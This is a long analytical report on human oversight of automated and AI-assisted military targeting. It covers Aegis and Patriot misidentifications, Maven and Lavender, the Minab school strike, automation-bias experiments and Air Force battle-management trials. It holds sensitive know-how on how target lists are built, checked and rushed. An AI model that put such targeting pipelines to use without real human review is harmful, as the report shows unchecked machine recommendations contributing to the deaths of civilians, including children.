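### More automation or more authority

Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired. However, Aegis could not tell an Airbus from an F-14, so more automation would not necessarily have saved the airliner. An automatic mode set to fire at any approaching "assumed enemy" would also have shot it down. A mode set to spare climbing aircraft would have let it pass, but would also have spared any climbing attacker. Crowe pointed out that a hostile aircraft at the airliner's true altitude could still have attacked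 the ship.

More automation of the same kind would have removed the last person who might have doubted Patriot's classification. Better automation could have helped. The British inquiry wanted much narrower classification criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, though narrow criteria may miss a missile that intelligence has overlooked.

Giving people more authority does not solve the problem either. The crew of the Vincennes had to take every important step themselves, and they still shot down an airliner. In Iraq, the Air Force responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this practically took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

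In each case, the lack of a usable second source of information was a bigger problem than any lack of authority to refuse to fire. The captain of the Vincennes had tactical command of the Sides, whose crew could see the aircraft climbing, and a short question over the radio might have exposed the error. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had much less chance of getting a useful answer. When an attack leaves no time for even one question, people have to check beforehand, by choosing the system's criteria, planning safe routes for friendly aircraft and deciding when to turn on the automatic mode.

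### What changed

Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to label all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. Besides the display changes, Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. These proposals address the known errors, but the inquiry did not test whether they would help crews under similar stress.

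The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander recommended that the crew of every aircraft check its identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The check would reveal a fault that existed at take-off, but not one that developed later.

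The US Army increased supervision of Patriot's firing decisions. It also included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other posts before they became expert.

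Equipment is also hard to change late in development. *Machine Failing* blames a process in which contractors settle the design first and let soldiers try it only near the end. Hawley recalled testing an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway because the money had already been spent.

Operational tests of later software provide the best evidence on whether the Patriot reforms worked. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in these tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

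## Machine learning in targeting, 2017–2026

The Patriot computer that misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile in 2003 applied criteria that programmers had written by hand. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used software that derives its criteria from examples to search drone video for militant hideouts. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in a campaign that hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

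### How a program learns to recognise a missile launcher

A programmer could write rules describing a mobile missile launcher as a vehicle more than 12 metres long with at least four axles and a cylinder on top. If the program mistook a lorry loaded with pipes for a launcher, anyone could read the rules and see why. But the rules would have to cover every viewing angle, shadow and coat of paint, and nobody managed to write enough of them.

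Learned recognition replaces the rules with a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns the brightness of a picture's pixels into a score for each possible label. People first label thousands of pictures. A training program then compares the network's scores for a picture with the correct label, calculates how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. After millions of repetitions, the network can usually recognise launchers in new pictures if they resemble the training pictures.

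Nobody chooses which features the network uses. If most launchers in the training pictures stood on sand and most lorries on tarmac, the network may have learned to tell sand from tarmac. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift from hand-written rules to training across military decision support. It also warns against treating the resulting systems as one technology, because criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. A network that recognises vehicles, for example, fails in different ways from a language model that summarises reports.

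A change of sensor can ruin a network's accuracy. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it in 2021 on images of several missiles from almost overhead. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that the program was right about 25% of the time, though its stated confidence was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," General Daniel Simpson told Defense One (quoted in Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Simpson blamed the training data. The network computes its confidence score from the same weights as the label, so the score can stay high when an image is unlike anything in the training set.

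Terrain and weather also affect how accurately software identifies targets. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and that snow roughly halved Maven's accuracy. Those figures describe older software. An enemy can also deliberately make targets harder to identify with nets, paint or decoys. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer whom Livingstone interviewed, finds autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

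Even a small rise in the error rate matters if there are many harmless objects about. Suppose, with invented figures, that an area contains 100 launchers and 10,000 lorries:

| Conditions | Launchers found | Lorries mistaken for launchers | Detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training pictures | 90 | 50 (0.5%) | 64% |
| After snowfall | 60 | 500 (5%) | 11% |

Engineers could make the program report only its highest-scoring detections, but it would then miss more launchers. They could also retrain it on snowy pictures, once they had collected and labelled some. Until then, operators might see no sign on the screen that the detections had become much less reliable. The expert systems of the 1980s failed just as abruptly in situations their rules did not cover, but their users could at least read the rule the system had applied.

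### From a drone picture to a strike

Suppose a drone films a launcher parked in a desert. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described in March 2026 what Maven does with such information, and Klare reports the description. With the human checks added, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. **Sensor data.** Maven collects drone and satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other reports.
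2. **Detection.** A vision model marks an object in the drone video and scores it as a launcher.
3. **Fusion.** The software places the detection on a shared map with other reports from the same spot, such as a radio signal. Manson described the result to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that carry coordinates, elevation and a label of friend or foe.
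4. **Nomination.** An analyst proposes the launcher as a target, or the software suggests it and ranks it against others.
5. **Weapon pairing.** Maven finds the friendly unit best placed to attack, and proposes a weapon and a direction of approach.
6. **Review.** Officers and lawyers check that the target is military, compare it with lists of protected places and weigh the likely harm to civilians. A commander approves or refuses.
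7. **Strike and assessment.** The unit fires. The system then processes the damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

Maven is therefore a decision support system, but the reviewers in the sixth step get most of their information from the first five. A lawyer can judge whether it is lawful to destroy a launcher at a given place, but usually has to rely on others to identify the object as a launcher.

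Fixed targets follow a shorter path. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that American planners choose "deliberate" targets such as bases in advance, from lists they have built up over decades. AI is currently designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets. A base can therefore enter at the fourth step with a label that an analyst assigned years ago, without a new check by a vision model.

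### Maven's growth

Baptist News Global reports that in its first test, Maven took more than 12 hours to work through the steps of a strike, which a staff of 2,000 had done in 45 minutes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Four years and ten versions later, 20 people with Maven could match that staff. The comparison covers labour and speed but not how many mistakes each group made.

In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, to Maven. Users could then ask the system to list and rank, for example, radar stations or senior commanders. Developments Today puts Palantir's Maven contract at $1.3 billion. Livingstone reports that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget, and pushed all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

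Maven is also part of a larger plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which is meant to let any service's sensors guide any other service's weapons. The Pentagon has been trying to connect its command systems since the 1960s, when Earnest criticised the attempt to design such a system all at once. Maven spread in the way he recommended, starting with one modest task and adding others as users found it helpful. Stanley said that it replaced "eight or nine systems" that commanders previously had to consult. Using one system is convenient, but a wrong record in it can reach everyone who might have questioned it.

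### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used similar software in Gaza before the United States used Maven on this scale. Its Gospel system proposes buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that Israeli intelligence used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 in a day during the fighting of 2021.

NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that the Israeli army used Lavender to profile more than 37,000 human targets. The fullest account is by Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. According to them, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A check of several hundred names early in the war found that about 90% were correct, and the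 army then approved the lists for general use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate in the sample held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. Reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds a name, or 18,500 hours at half an hour a name. The 20-second check would have done little to correct the list, because it could remove women but not men whom the program had mistaken for militants.

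The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The military and the six insiders agree that the database existed but disagree about how officers used it. The insiders tell much the same story, which is substantial evidence, but they are anonymous, and the army has not published the sample, its definition of an error, or records of how long reviews took.

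### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to experts cited by RTÉ.

One team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If a proper review takes 30 minutes (an assumption), 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work. Finishing that in a day would take about 21 teams working around the clock, or 63 teams on eight-hour shifts. Over the whole 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, which would keep just over seven teams busy around the clock.

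Staff can check fixed targets before a war, so these figures do not prove that the reviews were rushed. The 500 hours would need one and a half teams if spread over two weeks, but seven if the final list had to be ready in three days. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left staff with drastically less time than in past conflicts. With Maven, they compiled and vetted lists in minutes instead of hours.

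### The school at Minab

The first day's targets included a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school beside it. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The school had announced at most half an hour before the strike that it was closing because of the war, and many parents were still on their way.

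The building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was separated from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed a fence, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. But The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody saw the analyst's note and that the system it was entered in did not connect to the main intelligence database.

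The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) therefore still listed the school as a military target in 2026. It passed this label to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, whose officers produced the coordinates. According to the preliminary findings, outdated data caused the mistake. The officials who described these findings to The New York Times had considered whether AI was responsible, but thought ordinary human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have compared old and new images or found the school on the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

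In July, however, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). They said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were part of the software in which staff developed the targets.

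Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some of the staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

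Staff who might have caught the error had also lost their jobs. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams helped draw up lists of places that forces must not strike, including schools, and suggested smaller weapons where civilians lived nearby (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%. ProPublica reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

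### Weighing the explanations

Erfan's article describes several failures that compounded one another, although its headline says the Pentagon blamed AI. The first was a wrong label, which could have misled planners who had no machine-learning software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for an arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

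The bypassed warnings were probably a more serious failure than the outdated record, because an outdated record is dangerous only if nobody checks it. If CNN's sources are right, commanders in the Minab case received computer warnings and chose to proceed without resolving them. In the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, by contrast, the computer mislabelled the aircraft and gave the crew no sign that the label was in doubt.

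Maven still contributed to the problem, because it let staff assemble a very long list quickly, which increased the number of old records that someone had to check. The staff also seem to have believed that Maven was doing some of the checking, which Palantir considered the military's job. Such a belief is a form of automation bias, but warning staff about the bias would not have corrected it. They needed to know exactly which checks the software had performed on each target.

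Maven's recommendation and the military's own records agreed because both used the same label. Anyone who counted them as two sources made the same mistake as the crew that fired on the Tornado. A recent satellite image would have been an independent source. The New York Times reports that officers are expected to use such images to update older DIA data, and in March investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

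Nearly all this evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency or blame another. The Pentagon has not released records of who opened the school's file, for how long, and which warnings they dismissed, which would answer many of the open questions. The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, but by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon was still withholding the findings on 26 November.

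The clearest public finding comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which also counted 157 dead. EconoTimes reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by directing the strike at a civilian building.

### Whether faster targeting can spare civilians

American commanders argue that Maven makes war less dangerous for their own side and could make it less dangerous for civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. If forces find a launcher in five minutes instead of an hour, they may destroy it before it fires at a city, or while it is still in open country. Software can also compare more images than analysts have time to look at, and estimate whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

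Giving people more time does not guarantee a better decision. In August 2021 American officers watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours, became convinced it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A program that had checked the driver's employer or detected the children might have prevented their deaths.

The Minab case offers some support for this argument. The evidence that the building was a school was public and visible in satellite images, and a program could have compared the 2013 and 2018 images in seconds. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new check should help most if it draws on sources other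 than the target database, and it will help only if officers cannot dismiss its warnings as easily as they dismissed earlier ones.

So far this is evidence of what the software could do. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven, and even a lower rate could mean more deaths if the number of strikes rose. For example, if people working alone chose the wrong target in 2% of 300 strikes a day, there would be six wrong strikes. If software halved the error rate but raised the number of strikes to 1,000, there would be ten. Albergotti, who mostly defends the technology, concedes that it could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

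The result therefore depends on how commanders use the time the software saves. They could have reviewed each target on the first day for longer, but they attacked more targets instead, with fewer specialists to protect civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems generate as many promising targets as possible but do not assess whether striking them all will win the war. Nine months after the campaign began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

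### Rules for weapons that fire alone

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, addresses a different danger. The 2023 version, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum.

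The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of them before development and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too sudden or heavy for people to handle, as Aegis and Patriot do in their automatic modes. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

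None of this would have stopped the Minab strike. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, and Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them. The laws of war and the military's targeting procedures required a check of the school, but the directive sets no minimum time for a person to review a recommendation before approving it. Under the directive, a weapon is no more autonomous if an officer approves its target after five seconds than after an hour. Feinberg's memo of March 2026 increased the use of Maven without bringing it under the directive's reviews.

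Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about the same kind of weapon. The company allowed Claude to work within Maven, but refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and argued that the law and its own policies should set the limits, not a supplier. This argument has some merit, since a company that can withdraw a tool during a war has power over military operations without being accountable to voters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement quoted by NDTV that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

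On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Military contractors were also to stop doing business with the company. The armed forces could not remove Claude immediately, and *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that they used AI in the strikes despite the order. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI. In June, in a lawsuit over one of Elon Musk's data centres, the administration said it had also used Grok, the model from Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

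Accounts of what Claude did in the war differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. These descriptions may partly overlap, because a summary can determine which site an analyst looks at next.

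## Experiments on how people use machine advice, 1999–2026

Accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns show that crews sometimes accept a machine's mistake, but they are too few and too varied to establish how often this happens or what prevents it. Experimenters can study both questions by giving many people the same task, deciding in advance when the machine will be wrong, and counting how many people follow its bad advice.

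### Missing an event and obeying a wrong instruction

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that she and her colleagues ran in the 1990s with 80 students at a simulated cockpit. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

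The aid could mislead them in two ways. An omission error means missing an event because the machine fails to flag it, and a commission error means obeying a wrong instruction although other information contradicts it. Each student faced 100 events:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
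| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Skitka gives the totals and the numbers of errors, and the rest follows by subtraction.)

Students with the aid obeyed almost two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and only one of them obeyed none. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, reported that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided students did better, because the aid gained them about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gains and losses would have cancelled out once it failed on about 20 events in 100. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, which is reasonable for reading gauges but not for decisions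 about missiles.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Although they knew it could be wrong, they still followed its instructions without checking gauges they knew to be accurate, even when the gauges contradicted it.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) used a military task and a much larger sample of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). Respondents learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden.

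After each answer, a supposed team member usually offered advice, and respondents could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether its advice was right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, their chance of changing depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn scored from quiz questions, familiarity with AI, and experience of using or programming computers. The estimated chance was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers conclude that people who know nothing about AI distrust it slightly, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more are better balanced.

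The curve is real but modest. It includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a fall from 25% to 16% could mean better judgement or worse. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate analysis, however, among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at accepting good corrections and ignoring bad ones.

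Most respondents could barely do the task. With no time limit and nothing hidden, they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

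| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed an AI's wrong advice on the easier pictures | 8% | 18% |

The last row gives estimates adjusted for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues also report unadjusted rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. These are much lower because the same errors are divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public responded almost equally to both.

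Military education may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that, because cadets were not assigned to West Point at random. The cadets volunteered, were better at recognising the aircraft, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background. But within that model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. This fits poorly with the nine-country study, where AI background was the proposed explanation for better judgement. Something else about the cadets seems to have mattered, perhaps their training, their motivation or how the academy selects them.

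On algorithm aversion the two groups appear identical. Kahn and colleagues count it in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice. The count is doubtful, however. If the advice was right in about half the rounds, as the random design implies, people failed to act on good advice about 90% of the time. That is hard to believe unless the total includes everyone who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Cadets would have been in that position more often, so equal totals could conceal a real difference. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the program from confidence in one's first answer. (Their historical example is also weak. They say the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct identification by Aegis, which had made none.)

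In 2024 Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets about their trust in AI. In 2025 Lushenko published a conjoint experiment on the US military's trust in AI, in which participants judged descriptions whose features varied at random. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of this work, some of the military samples trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and oversee it. The West Point cadets held similar views, and were both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers than the public. But stated trust does not reliably predict behaviour. Skitka's students, for example, underrated their aid but followed its advice anyway.

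### The Air Force's battle-management trials

In the surveys, each person gets a single piece of advice about a single picture. The US Air Force has run experiments that more closely resemble a command post, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each event in Las Vegas, software companies and a military team spend about two weeks building planning tools beside battle managers, the people who assign aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then work through simulated combat with and without the tools.

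In the first trial, which the Air Force describes in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the tools listed the possible and permissible actions for an object, such as attacking or rescuing it. The second trial concerned the choice of a weapon, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025). *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third, in which the tools produced complete courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, linked all three tasks.

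| Trial | People alone | Software | People using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline | Three times as many valid options; error rate like people's | Decided seven times faster; no error rate given |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; error rate like people's | No separate figures given |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool | No figures given |
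| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50–60 minutes (one officer's account) | No error rates given | Five or six tasks in that time (same officer) |

The last column matters most for human control, and it is nearly empty. None of the releases gives the number of errors people made when they used the tools, or how many of the software's errors they caught. Without those figures, we can't tell whether crews correct most bad plans or approve them faster than they used to write their own. The Department of War says that the second trial compared people alone with people using the software on speed, quantity and quality, so the Air Force presumably has some of this information.

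There are other reasons to be cautious about the third trial's comparison of 97% with 48%. It compares the best of seven tools with typical human performance, and Henley does not give the other tools' scores, the number of people or plans, how plans were judged "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans a machine had written. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents and unclassified stand-ins for real data. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and converted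 the text beforehand. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

These conditions favoured the software, but staffs in war also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read. Ohlund's remark that "the computer does not forget" describes a real advantage. The trial is good evidence that software can produce sound plans from well-prepared data, but weaker evidence about how experienced planners perform with equipment they know.

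The order of the runs could also have exaggerated the gains in the first trial. Battle managers did the baseline run first, so they had already practised when they used the tools in a similar scenario. The RAND crews of the 1950s increased their capacity severalfold through practice alone. A fairer design would have half the crews start with the tools.

Speed figures depend heavily on what the Air Force counts. For the second trial, Ohlund reported a sixteen-fold increase in the speed of recommendations, while Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold increase in plans per minute. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read all the solutions to one problem. In practice the officer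 would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking matters almost as much as the final choice.

Bad plans may also be hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some of the machine's plans in the second trial were unworkable, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The third trial did not fully test for such errors, because the simulation could not model weather properly and staff announced its effects manually.

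Linking tools compounds such errors. If three tools were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that MASH passed data between different companies' tools, but not how often the final plans were valid. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still under way. Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* again describes faster decisions but gives no numbers.

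### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Designers and officials have proposed many ways to stop people relying too much on machines, but experimenters have tested few of them on people doing military work.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes software that **shows its uncertainty** by attaching a confidence level to each recommendation, and that exchanges explanations with its operator. Maathuis and Cools tested this in a simulation that used equations to represent the operator's trust and workload, so the results depend on their assumptions about people. The closest evidence from human subjects is that West Point cadets were more cautious with an adviser labelled as still in testing. But that label describes the whole system and doesn't help people judge a single doubtful answer. A confidence score could help, but only if it falls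 when the software faces cases it can't handle reliably. The Air Force's missile-recognition program failed to lower its confidence in such cases in 2021.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. This calls for caution about the second DASH trial, in which some tools explained their rankings. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the explanations gave battle managers more confidence. The published results do not show whether they also helped anyone reject a bad recommendation.

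Training has worked better, but only partly. In a study of simulated flight, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because trained people know to be suspicious of the machine's instructions, but have nothing to prompt a check when it fails to flag an event. Practising with a machine that has been set up to make errors should teach more than a lecture, because people would learn what its mistakes look like. The exercises would have to include silent failures and vary the errors, or crews would learn to catch only the ones they had practised. Patriot crews who had trained on the incidents of 2003 still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script.

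In both aircraft surveys, every respondent gave an answer before seeing any advice, and the public still followed wrong advice in 18% of the easier cases. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the surveys can't show whether requiring a human judgement first helped. Doing so might also make people cling to a wrong first answer. The DASH tools gave their advice first. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in the third trial, valued the AI's plans as a "starting point". Starting from the AI's plan saves time, but it means that the officer never forms an independent view to compare with the machine's.

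Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the machine did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. Two people are not independent reviewers if they watch the same display and each can assume that the other is checking. A second reviewer would probably be more useful with a different source of information and no knowledge of what the first person decided.

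Holding people accountable is not enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots later remembered seeing signals that they had expected but that had not been there, which is a good reason to record what operators look at instead of relying on their accounts.

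### From a survey to a war

Because the researchers randomly assigned the advice each person received, the surveys can show cause and effect within their task. They show almost conclusively, for example, that describing an adviser as well tested makes cadets more willing to follow it. But they can't predict how often an officer in a war will approve a wrong target.

One reason is that their advisers were wrong about half the time, and respondents got no feedback that would have shown them this. A military system that people keep using will usually be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The surveys may therefore understate the reliance that builds up over months of good results. The surveys also measured only commission errors, because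 respondents who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

Danger and fatigue could change the results in either direction. A tired operator may check less, and one who fears an incoming missile may fire on weak evidence, but an operator who is afraid of killing friendly forces may check more than a student taking part for course credit. The results also leave out the effect of rank, because the survey's adviser was an anonymous team member whom anyone could ignore. A lieutenant may hesitate to reject a recommendation from software that a general has praised. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell operators to trust a program more than it deserves, the fault lies with the commanders who wrote them, and tests of individual judgement will not detect it.

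The DASH trials are closer to real conditions because they use crews, time pressure and working software. In these trials, the Air Force could insert wrong recommendations, withhold some warnings and vary who sees the machine's plan first. It could then publish how many of the errors the crews caught.

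## Language models as military planners and advisers, 2023–2026

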